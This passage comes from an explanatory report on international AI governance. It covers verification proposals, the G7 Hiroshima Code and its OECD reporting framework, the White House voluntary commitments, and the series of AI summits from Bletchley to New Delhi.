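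In 2025 Baker and several colleagues described six largely independent verification methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, ranging from security features in chips and separate monitoring devices to whistleblower programmes. A cheat would have to defeat every method in use, but many of the devices did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* is more pessimistic. It argues that some of the problems in verifying limits on advanced AI may have no technical solution, and it finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute.

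That last point may be a bigger obstacle than the engineering. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that once a country can reliably retaliate after an attack, more nuclear weapons add little, which gives it some reason to accept limits. They see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. A government that expected an agreement to leave it weaker would reject it even if verification were perfect.

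A government that signs an agreement can require companies on its territory to admit inspectors, as it already does with privately owned nuclear plants. This makes the dominance of private developers, which Guterres and others raised, less of a difficulty than it sounds. Confidentiality is a harder problem because a nuclear inspector weighs and measures material, while an AI inspector might see code or training methods worth billions to a competitor. For this reason, the verification studies deal at length with checks that reveal as little as possible.

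Afina and Lewis also objected that, as of June 2023, there was no hard scientific evidence that AI posed an existential risk. AI systems have become far more capable since then, but the objection still matters in practice, because people who agree that advanced AI is dangerous can still disagree about which measurement should trigger an inspection.

### Alternatives to an inspectorate

Afina and Lewis preferred other precedents. They suggested that AI products could reach the market in stages, after audits and risk assessments, as medicines do under the US Food and Drug Administration. Internationally, they suggested a body inspired by the IPCC, or an expanded role for the International Telecommunication Union, which revises its radio regulations at regular conferences. Regular revision would address Guterres's concern about rules going out of date.

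Other researchers tried to map the whole range of options. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, in *International AI Institutions* (2023), sorted existing proposals into seven types according to what the institution would do:

- build scientific consensus
- build political consensus and set norms
- coordinate policy and regulation
- enforce standards or restrictions
- stabilise a situation and respond to emergencies
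- conduct joint research
- distribute benefits and access

An AI version of the IAEA would belong mainly to the fourth type, although the real IAEA also distributes benefits. Much of the 2023 debate was about this type alone, out of the seven listed.

The Commission on Frontier AI, which would assess research somewhat as the IPCC does, was one of four institutions proposed together. An Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set international standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop advanced AI or buy access to it for countries that would otherwise go without. An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the computing power and model access they need to study safety. Separating these jobs makes each easier to negotiate, but it also gives up the IAEA's bargain, because a state could join the body that distributes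 technology without joining the one that checks how states use it.

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues retained the same bargain but proposed an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. It would examine whether a country's own regulators met agreed standards, much as ICAO audits national oversight of aviation. Participating countries would refuse imports of products made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and might also refuse to sell those jurisdictions chips and other inputs.

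Under this arrangement, an international agency would not have to enter private laboratories, and countries would have a commercial reason to take part. But the pressure depends on who joins, because few countries could afford to stop trading with the United States or China if either stayed out. The scheme also does not cover military AI, where governments probably have the most reason to cheat.

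At the other extreme, *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* considers an international monopoly on the technology, which is essentially what Oppenheimer's group wanted for dangerous nuclear work. Eighty years after that plan failed, Signore Galilei concluded in *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. The IAEA's later success only partly fits this conclusion. Partial measures limited how many countries acquired nuclear weapons, but the American and Soviet stockpiles grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

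### From an agency to draft treaties

No agency followed, and in 2024 the UN's advisory body declined to recommend one for the time being. Those who still wanted strict controls began drafting treaties themselves. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has long warned about superintelligence, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of training, track AI chips and verify their use, and ban some kinds of research. This goes well beyond the IAEA model because it would bind the two leading powers first, and it would need the support of both.

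In 2023 OpenAI's founders briefly suggested a milder limit, an agreed cap on how fast AI capability could grow each year, backed by the proposed agency. They did not explain how to measure that growth. They also thought it "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop the creation of superintelligence, since that would require something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail.

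## October 2023: the G7 code of conduct and its soft-law precedents

While commentators debated whether AI needed inspectors, the G7 governments were writing a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. The Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), named after the city where the G7 leaders met in May 2023, produced the code five months later, in October. In February 2025 the OECD opened a public reporting system for organisations that apply the code, and by the end of November 2026 they had filed 60 reports. The G7 and the OECD already had decades of experience with soft law, including one system that can cause serious problems for a country that ignores it.

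### Eleven actions

The G7's digital ministers issued a statement in September 2023, and on 30 October the leaders welcomed two documents. The first lists eleven Guiding Principles for organisations that develop advanced AI. The second, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, expands those principles into eleven actions. In their statement, the leaders promised to keep both documents under review because the technology was changing quickly (G7, 2023).

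Under the Code, developers should test their systems before and after release, using outside testers as well as their own. They should look for dangers including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city". Developers should also publish a report on every significant new release, protect their models from theft, label AI-generated content where technically feasible, and respect privacy and copyright. Many of the actions include qualifiers such as "where appropriate". The Code sets no thresholds, deadlines or minimum scores, so two companies could follow the same action in very different ways.

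The G7 presented the Code as a stopgap for use "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". It also let each jurisdiction apply the actions in its own way. This flexibility probably made agreement easier, because the European Union was then negotiating its AI Act while the United States and Japan relied mainly on voluntary measures. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, by the legal scholars Habuka and Socol de la Osa, compared the members' AI rules and found them highly interoperable despite these differences.

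The governments had promised to develop tools for monitoring the Code, and Italy pursued this when it chaired the G7 in 2024. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), the members asked the OECD to find a suitable mechanism, following a commitment ministers made at Trento in March. The OECD piloted a questionnaire that summer and launched the final version in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit.

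### From privacy guidelines to AI principles

The OECD was writing rules of this kind long before governments worried about AI. In 1980 its members adopted guidelines on privacy and the flow of personal data across borders, because they feared that differing national data laws would obstruct trade. The guidelines contained eight principles, including one that organisations should specify why they are collecting personal data. Although the guidelines were not binding, governments drew on them when they legislated. The preamble to Australia's Privacy Act of 1988 refers to them.

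In April 2016 the G7's information technology ministers met in Takamatsu, Japan. The host, communications minister Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister in 2025, proposed that the G7 work with the OECD towards non-binding principles for AI research and development. The OECD adopted its AI Principles in May 2019, and a month later the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from them. Japan chaired the G7 in 2016, the G20 in 2019 and the G7 again in 2023, and its communications ministry helped drive the Hiroshima Process.

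The Code describes its list of actions as meant "to build on the existing OECD AI Principles", so those principles were a model for it. The case for the 1980 guidelines as a model is weaker. They are an early example of the OECD getting governments to agree on short, non-binding principles that could later become law, but their only clear links to the Code are a shared host and a similar form.

Another difference is that the OECD wrote the 1980 guidelines for governments, while the G7 wrote the Code for developers. The G7 had a more recent text to work from when addressing developers.

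### Wording from the White House

In July 2023 President Biden invited seven companies to Washington to announce promises about AI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The eight commitments covered testing, sharing information, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), rewarding outsiders who report flaws, marking AI-generated content, public reporting, research on risks to society, and using AI for society's benefit.

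All eight reappear in the Code, often in nearly the same words:

| Subject | White House commitments | G7 Code |
|---|---|---|
| Security | "insider threat detection program" | "insider threat detection program" |
| AI-generated content | "tools or APIs to determine if a particular piece of content was created" | "tools or APIs to allow users to determine if particular content was created" |
| Managing risks | "proactively manage the risks of AI so that its benefits can be realized" | "proactively manage the risks of advanced AI systems", "so that their benefits can be realized" |
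| Public benefit | "society's greatest challenges" | "the world's greatest challenges" |

The Code's wording is a more telling sign of its origins. The G7 offered the Code as voluntary guidance that organisations "may endorse", but several passages use phrases such as "organizations commit to", which would suit a signed pledge. This would make sense if the drafters were adapting a list of promises. Inflection AI was one of the companies that had made those promises, and its *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* also describes the Code as building on them and extending them beyond the United States.

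The similarity in wording between the White House commitments and the Code is about as strong as public evidence of influence gets, and American officials, who helped negotiate the Code, could easily have brought the language with them. The commitments were a model for the Code, though few people would have called them a precedent because they were only three months old.

The G7 added a good deal, including actions on international technical standards and personal data, and several references to human rights and democracy. But no companies signed the code, whereas named companies had backed the American commitments. Neither document set penalties. Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, acknowledged that there was no defined recourse if a company broke its word to the American government, but said the government would use "every lever" it had, according to KSL's *Top AI developers commit to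 security testing, clear labeling of AI-generated content*.

### What a company reports

The reporting framework partly makes up for the missing signatures, because each participating company puts its name to a set of answers. The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, ranging from risk evaluation to AI's benefits for society. A company must answer all of them and attest that the answers are true to the best of its knowledge. The OECD then publishes the answers in full.

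Before listing a report, OECD staff check that the organisation comes from an eligible country, that every question is answered and that the links work. They do not assess whether the answers are true or the practices are good, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Eligible countries are members of the OECD or GPAI and others that have adhered to the OECD's AI Principles. This excludes China, although China endorsed the G20's version of the principles.

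The OECD estimates that the questionnaire takes three to four hours, which can't include much internal discussion. Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants for *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, and learned that several Japanese companies found it a significant challenge to explain the process to the departments involved.

A company that never reports faces no penalty. A company that reports can appear under the "HAIP Brand", a public list that the OECD says is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. The OECD may remove a company that is ineligible, goes more than a year without a new report, or ignores a request for more information. It may also remove one that gave false information or acted against its own report. This last ground is potentially the most powerful, but the OECD's published rules do not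 specify who would investigate.

The deadline seems to be loosely enforced. At the end of November 2026, the OECD's page still carried reports from five organisations, including SoftBank and the Israeli developer AI21, that had filed nothing new for more than 19 months. The OECD may be keeping old reports as a record, but nothing on the page shows that these companies had missed a deadline.

### Tougher kinds of soft law

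Soft law can be much more demanding than this. One example is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 itself set up in 1989 to fight money laundering and which has its secretariat at the OECD's headquarters in Paris. Its 40 recommendations are not a treaty and no court enforces them, but teams of experts from other countries examine how well each government applies them, grade the results and publish a report. Countries with serious weaknesses go on one of two public lists, known informally as the grey and black lists. Banks then treat customers from those countries as riskier, so a listing can cost a country a great deal of money.

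The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises date from 1976 and set standards for companies on subjects such as labour, the environment and human rights. They do not legally bind companies, but every government that adheres to them must set up a national contact point, an office where a trade union or campaign group can complain about a company. The office offers mediation and publishes a statement at the end. It cannot order compensation, but Canada, for example, can withdraw trade support from a company that refuses to take part.

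The UN Global Compact, launched in 2000, is less demanding. Companies that join promise to follow ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and they report on their own progress each year. The UN does not audit these reports, but it expels companies that persistently fail to file them.

| System | Who answers | Outside check | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
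| FATF | Governments | Experts from other countries grade performance | Public listing, with financial costs |
| OECD enterprise guidelines | Companies that are the subject of a complaint | National contact point examines the case | Critical public statement |
| UN Global Compact | Companies that join | No audit of reports | Expulsion, mainly for not reporting |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Organisations that volunteer | OECD checks eligibility, completeness and links | Removal from a list |

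The Hiroshima framework most closely resembles the Global Compact. Both use annual self-reports and the same main sanction, although the resemblance alone does not show that anyone copied the Compact. The framework's questions are much more detailed than the Compact's ten principles. The G7 did not include FATF's outside examiners and grades or the enterprise guidelines' complaints procedure.

The drafters must have known about these omissions, since the G7 founded FATF and the OECD oversees the enterprise guidelines. Neither the Code nor the OECD's description of the framework gives a reason for them. The difference in subject matter is probably part of the reason. FATF examines governments, so a close copy would have assessed how well each G7 member supervised its AI companies, and in 2023 most members had no AI law to supervise them with. Trager and colleagues proposed a certification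 scheme that year that would have worked roughly this way, but no G7 government adopted it.

The companies' preferences are easier to document. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI helped develop the questionnaire, along with other organisations including research institutes and the non-profit SaferAI. When Ema and colleagues showed participants a sample ranking of the reports at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, some objected strongly. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* records the same objection, that ranking could penalise honesty and discourage companies from taking part. This worry is reasonable for a voluntary scheme, because a company that admits to a weakness would score worse than one that hides it unless somebody checks. But it is also an argument for checks like FATF's, which the OECD's scheme lacks.

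The Code asks companies to act in line with the enterprise guidelines, which already apply to multinational AI companies from adhering countries. In principle, a campaign group could therefore still use one of the stronger systems by taking an AI company to a national contact point, though it would have to base the complaint on the guidelines, not the Code. The OECD (2026) has since published *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which may make such complaints easier to formulate.

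### Who has reported

The OECD's public list shows 25 reports for 2025 and 35 for 2026, up to 30 November.

| Country | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| Other countries | 4 | 3 |

Organisations seem more likely to participate when their government leads the diplomacy. Japan, which started the process, supplied more reports than any other country in the first year. French organisations filed none that year but ten in 2026, when France chaired the G7 and hosted the launch of a new version of the framework. No organisation from Italy or the United Kingdom, both G7 members, filed a report in either year.

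Several leading developers have reported under the framework. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did so both times, and Google did so at least in 2025. Meta, which helped to design the framework, is not on the list. The participants also include a preparatory school in South Korea and some small consultancies, although the G7 had the "most advanced AI systems" in mind in 2023.

The OECD widened the framework further with version 2.0, launched on 28 May 2026. It has a simpler form for small and medium-sized firms, and separate questions for organisations that build models and those that only use them. More than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it, according to the OECD (2026). By the end of November, several of the better-known ones, including Amazon, Capgemini and Mistral AI, had not yet done so, though the OECD was accepting reports for its next analysis until 15 January 2027.

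Adding members does little to reduce the dangers listed in the Code, because those come mainly from a few large developers. It does make the framework look more successful, and small firms may well learn something from joining.

### What the reports reveal

In 2025 the OECD analysed the first 20 reports and found that developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which they would add safeguards. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but watermarks and similar technical markers were mostly still being trialled, mainly by larger firms. Companies that sell to other businesses tended to disclose information through contracts instead of publishing it.

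Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, reviewed 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of the framework's designers. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide policies, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on its models, so the reports are hard to compare. Most answers were too general to verify. Companies described their testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results, and many did not distinguish current practices from plans.

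Bogen and colleagues also noticed that some of the biggest developers, which had the most to disclose, answered by linking to documents on their own websites. Those pages can change after the report comes out, so a report that depends on them is a poor record of what the company was doing at the time. Keeping such a record is one of the main reasons to have annual reports.

The framework has been more useful inside companies. Many of the staff whom Ema and colleagues interviewed valued having to gather answers from different departments, which made people discuss who was responsible for what. The interviewees had chosen to take part and had written the reports themselves, so they were likely to view it favorably, but the benefit is plausible and does not depend on anyone outside the company reading the report.

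Version 2.0 addresses part of the comparison problem by adding tick-boxes to the written answers, so responses can be counted. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reports that 26 of the 31 organisations that filed between June and September 2026 build or use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Of those 26, 20 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, but only eight described looking at the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach. Such figures can reveal a gap across an industry, but they are based on what organisations say they do.

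### A test of the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the 16 companies kept the eight commitments from which the G7 took much of the Code's wording. It splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator, looking for evidence in what it had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Nobody has scored companies against the Code itself in this way.

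The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only that July, scored lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for leading developers, took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Results varied even more by commitment. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of them earned the points by default because they made no audio or image models. They scored lowest on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies got zero. Wang and colleagues report this average as 17% in one place and 23% in another; the company scores they describe fit the lower figure. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through their agreements with the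 US AI Safety Institute.

These scores measure disclosure. A company with excellent security that keeps quiet about it would get zero, and some secrecy about security is sensible. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. The study also does not compare their behaviour before and after 2023, so it cannot show how much of the good behaviour the commitments caused. The first signatories may have scored high only because the White House started with companies that were already doing most of what they promised.

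The study does establish that the commitments' wording was too loose. The researchers initially disagreed on a quarter of the cases and attributed much of this to ambiguity in the commitments. "Empowering trust and safety teams", for example, could describe almost anything. The Code has the same weakness because it shares so much of the commitments' text, and the detail it adds is often qualified by "as appropriate".

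Wang and colleagues accept that voluntary measures have advantages, since companies can try different ways of meeting the same aim and governments with different legal systems can support a single text. They recommend making commitments more precise, directing them at the companies they suit, and letting the public verify the results. The OECD has moved towards the second recommendation by separating model developers from other firms, and its published reports give outsiders a starting point for verification. Verification itself is harder to add, because companies can leave a voluntary scheme when it becomes uncomfortable. Ema and colleagues suggested leaving audits to bodies outside the framework. This would keep companies reporting, but the outside bodies would need the access and authority to check the reports.

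## November 2023: the Bletchley summit and the summits that followed

Two days after the G7 leaders welcomed their code of conduct, the United Kingdom opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. South Korea, France and India have since hosted later summits, and Switzerland will host the fifth in 2027. The series has no founding treaty or secretariat, so each host can choose its own theme and guests. Over the first four summits, the subject moved from the dangers of frontier AI towards investment and development.

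### Why Britain called a summit

Sunak reportedly went to Washington in June 2023 with plans for a watchdog, a shared research body and a summit. The summit was by far the easiest to carry out because it needed only a host and willing participants, while the other two would have required governments to agree on powers, money and probably a legal text. Sunak announced the summit during the visit, less than five months before it took place.

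*AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to the summit, sets out five objectives: to reach a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI, agree on a process for future cooperation, discuss what individual organisations should do, find topics for joint research, and show how safe AI could be used for good. The organisers concentrated on misuse, such as an attacker using AI to make a biological weapon, and on loss of control over advanced systems. They left bias, misinformation and mass automation to national governments and to existing work at the OECD, GPAI, the Council of Europe and the G7.

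The British organisers also limited the meeting to about 100 participants from governments, companies, universities and civil society. More than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and experts complained in an open letter that the summit was a missed opportunity because it neglected existing harms and gave the people affected too little say. The narrow agenda probably helped governments agree within two days, but it left many subjects for later hosts to add.

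### The argument over China

China's invitation was the most disputed. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, urged him to withdraw it, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. Sunak told critics in a speech a week before the summit that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to involve all the leading AI powers. China sent a vice-minister of science and technology, who joined the first day's discussions.

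The second day was more selective. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), leaders of ten countries and the European Union met ten AI companies to discuss working together on testing. China was not among the ten countries, so Sunak could get its signature on the summit's main text and still tell his critics that it had no part in the most sensitive discussion.

### What the signatories agreed

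Twenty-eight countries and the European Union supported *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. New Zealand joined them in October 2024. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental, and that their developers had a particularly strong responsibility for making them safe.

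The signatories promised to identify risks of shared concern, build a scientific understanding of them, and each develop their own policies in response, "collaborating as appropriate". They also promised to support an international research network and meet again in 2024. The Declaration has no thresholds for dangerous models, no duties that anyone could check, and no penalties. Its main achievement was getting the United States and China to sign the same description of the danger. A minister told the UK Parliament that the summit had also commissioned a scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio.

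### Precedents for the summit

In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) compared the summit to the wartime work at Bletchley Park, where Alan Turing and others broke the Enigma cipher. The comparison served to justify the summit, but codebreaking offers no guidance on how to run a diplomatic meeting. Commentators have proposed four precedents that are more practical: G7 and G20 summits, UN climate conferences, the Nuclear Security Summits and the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. Neither the organisers' introduction nor the Declaration mentions the last three. Both refer to existing international efforts, but as work that the summit should complement.

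G7 and G20 meetings are the strongest candidate for a model for the AI summits. Jonathan Black, one of the two representatives whom Sunak appointed to prepare the summit, had earlier been Britain's "sherpa", the official who negotiates on a leader's behalf before G7 and G20 meetings. Like those meetings, the AI summits have a changing host, a statement that officials negotiate in advance and no permanent staff. The overlap in personnel and procedure is fairly good evidence of influence, although governments run many other summits this way.

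Bletchley resembled the UN climate conferences at most in name, although they are the most familiar comparison in public debate. The climate conferences are meetings of the parties to a treaty, with a permanent secretariat in Bonn and almost every state taking part. Bletchley had none of these features. The later summits in Paris and New Delhi, with their long guest lists and public events, look more like climate conferences, but they have no treaty either.

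The Nuclear Security Summits would have been a more useful model. President Barack Obama started them in 2010 to keep nuclear material away from terrorists, and leaders met four times, the last in 2016. Governments brought voluntary national pledges, nicknamed "house gifts", instead of negotiating a treaty, and groups of governments offered joint pledges called "gift baskets". Each summit gave leaders a reason to finish what they had promised at the one before. Ukraine, for example, pledged in 2010 to give up its highly enriched uranium, and the last of it left the country in March 2012, days before the second summit.

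Analysts have compared the AI summits with this series, but there is no public sign that the British organisers drew on it. They adopted the voluntary approach without asking each government for a specific pledge. The nearest equivalents to such pledges were the British and American announcements of national AI safety institutes.

Before Bletchley, campaigners and researchers were the ones citing Asilomar in the AI debate. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Scientists had voluntarily paused some of these experiments the year before. The participants agreed that most could resume, with stricter containment for more dangerous work, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into guidelines for the research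 it funded.

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, held a conference at Asilomar that produced the Asilomar AI Principles. The institute cited them in its open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. But governments led the Bletchley summit, and the participants did not agree to any pause. The summits also lack an advantage that the biologists at Asilomar had. A public agency paid for much of the biologists' work and could attach conditions to its grants, whereas companies pay for most frontier AI.

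### Seoul and the companies' promises

South Korea and the United Kingdom jointly hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders from ten countries and the European Union, the same group that had discussed testing at Bletchley, agreed on a declaration, which the Australian government reproduces in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed on a longer statement. China signed neither document. Both texts put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety, so the agenda had begun to widen before Donald Trump returned to the White House.

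The more important result was a set of company promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen developers signed at first, including Zhipu AI from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, according to a UK government press release. Each agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France, explaining how it would assess its models, at what threshold a risk would become intolerable, and how it would stay below that threshold. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not reduce the risk enough. This was the closest the summits came to the biologists' pause, although each company would set its own threshold and decide whether it had reached it.

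Four more companies had joined by December 2025, making 20. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has kept count of the frameworks. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies that had published one. The December edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still listed twelve:

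| Position in December 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Framework published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Something narrower published | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

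The second and third rows come from METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The last row includes all three Chinese signatories and Mistral, the best-known developer in France, which hosted the summit that was the deadline.

Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks before Seoul, so the Commitments cannot have prompted those. The deadline seems to have affected other companies, though. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, as the Paris summit approached. After the summit, no other signatory published a framework for the rest of the year.

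*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling 2025) assessed twelve frameworks and found many promises too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would score only 51%, but that is still almost three times the median score. The gap suggests that most companies could improve a good deal by copying one another.

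The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had issued fuller versions by July 2026. It found that some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the final decision. It also noted that American and European compliance deadlines were approaching, so some of the recent improvement may be due more to law than to the promises made in Seoul.

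### Paris and the two refusals

France renamed its meeting the AI Action Summit and held it on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-host. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement calling for AI that was open, inclusive, ethical and sustainable. They also discussed AI's energy use, which had not been discussed at any earlier summit. President Macron announced €109 billion of planned investment in French AI. Governments, foundations and companies also launched Current AI, a fund for AI projects in the public interest, with an initial $400 million.

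The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the statement. The US government gave no official reasons, according to the Law Gazette, but Vice President JD Vance made the administration's attitude clear. He said he had come "to talk about AI opportunity" rather than safety (Shivaram, 2025, for NPR). He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry and that countries partnering with authoritarian governments on AI would regret it. He was unlikely to sign a statement that promised inclusive governance and already had China's support.

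The British government said it wanted a stronger declaration. Twycross (2025), a minister replying to a question in the House of Lords, wrote that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. She repeated almost word for word what the government had told reporters five months earlier, and did not identify any passage the government would have changed. However, a British source told the trade publication PYMNTS that the government had objected to specific language it could not get amended.

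Many observers suspected that Britain was simply following Washington. Downing Street denied this, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, and Britain signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it difficult to see what in the statement the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade association, welcomed the refusal partly because it would help members keep working with American partners. The stated reason fits Britain's earlier emphasis on security, but a wish to stay close to the Trump administration could also explain the refusal, and the public evidence is not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

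### New Delhi and the plans for Geneva

India hosted the AI Impact Summit from 16 to 21 February 2026. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed the summit's declaration by the time it closed, and that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total to 91 three days later. The United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia and Iran all endorsed the declaration.

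Doing so committed them to little. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) reproduces the text, in which governments mostly "take note of" voluntary projects, such as a charter on spreading access to AI and a shared library of testing tools called the Trusted AI Commons. The word "risk" occurs 18 times in the Bletchley Declaration, counting plurals and compounds, but neither "risk" nor "safety" occurs in the New Delhi declaration. The nearest equivalent is a short passage on "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" that favours "industry-led voluntary measures". Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

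| Summit | Signatories of the main text | Notable refusals or absences | Main theme | Lasting product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, later also New Zealand | None | Dangers of frontier AI | International AI Safety Report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU; ministers: 27 countries and the EU | China | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
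| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union | United States, United Kingdom | AI in the public interest, sustainability and investment | Current AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations | None among the leading AI powers | Access to AI and development | Voluntary projects, too new to judge |

The change came partly from the hosts. Macron wanted investors to see France as a centre for AI, and India wanted poorer countries to share in the benefits. It also came from the wider attendance. Most of the countries that joined after Bletchley have no frontier developers of their own, so they had more to gain from cheaper access to AI than from rules for models made elsewhere.

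Switzerland will hold the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives equal weight to AI as a source of prosperity and to its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use", which would bring safety back into the programme. The Swiss government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, director-general of CERN from 2016 to 2025, as its delegate for the summit. The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Swissinfo (2026).

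### Would a secretariat have helped?

Critics of the series argue that it loses its purpose with each new host. Nobody is responsible for checking whether governments kept the promises they made at the last meeting, and a host can replace a subject it finds awkward. The NPR presenter who introduced Shivaram's report from Paris said the summit was "becoming less and less about safety". *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, discusses making the series more institutional to give it a clearer agenda and a more sustained effect.

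Defenders of the summits can reply that the loose format kept rival states attending. A government that dislikes one statement can decline to sign it and return the following year, as the United States did, without the legal and political difficulty of leaving a treaty. China might not have come to Bletchley if attending had meant accepting permanent obligations, and the United States would probably have rejected any body that imposed them after January 2025.

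The record supports this reply only in part. The United States and China have endorsed the same main text at two of the four summits, Bletchley and New Delhi. The Bletchley text described the risks seriously but imposed few duties, and the New Delhi text left out the description of the risks as well. A voluntary format does not guarantee attendance, since Russia stayed away from the last Nuclear Security Summit, which was just as voluntary. Countries can also leave treaties, as the United States decided to do with the UN climate convention.

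The nuclear summits also had no treaty or permanent secretariat of their own, yet they kept to one subject for six years and got governments to remove dangerous material. They had a committed sponsor in Obama, a goal that few governments opposed, and specific pledges that came up again at the next meeting. A secretariat could have preserved the AI summits' records and reminded governments of their statements, but the Bletchley signatories had promised very little that anyone could follow up. The Seoul Commitments did set a specific task and a deadline. Twelve companies completed the task, and later summits set no comparable deadline for the other eight.

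## From November 2023: the national AI safety institutes

In the week of the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government body to test advanced AI. The British copied a unit that had bought vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the Americans used an agency that has worked on measurement standards since 1901. Neither country based its design on the international agencies that dominated the debate in 2023.

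### London and the Vaccine Taskforce

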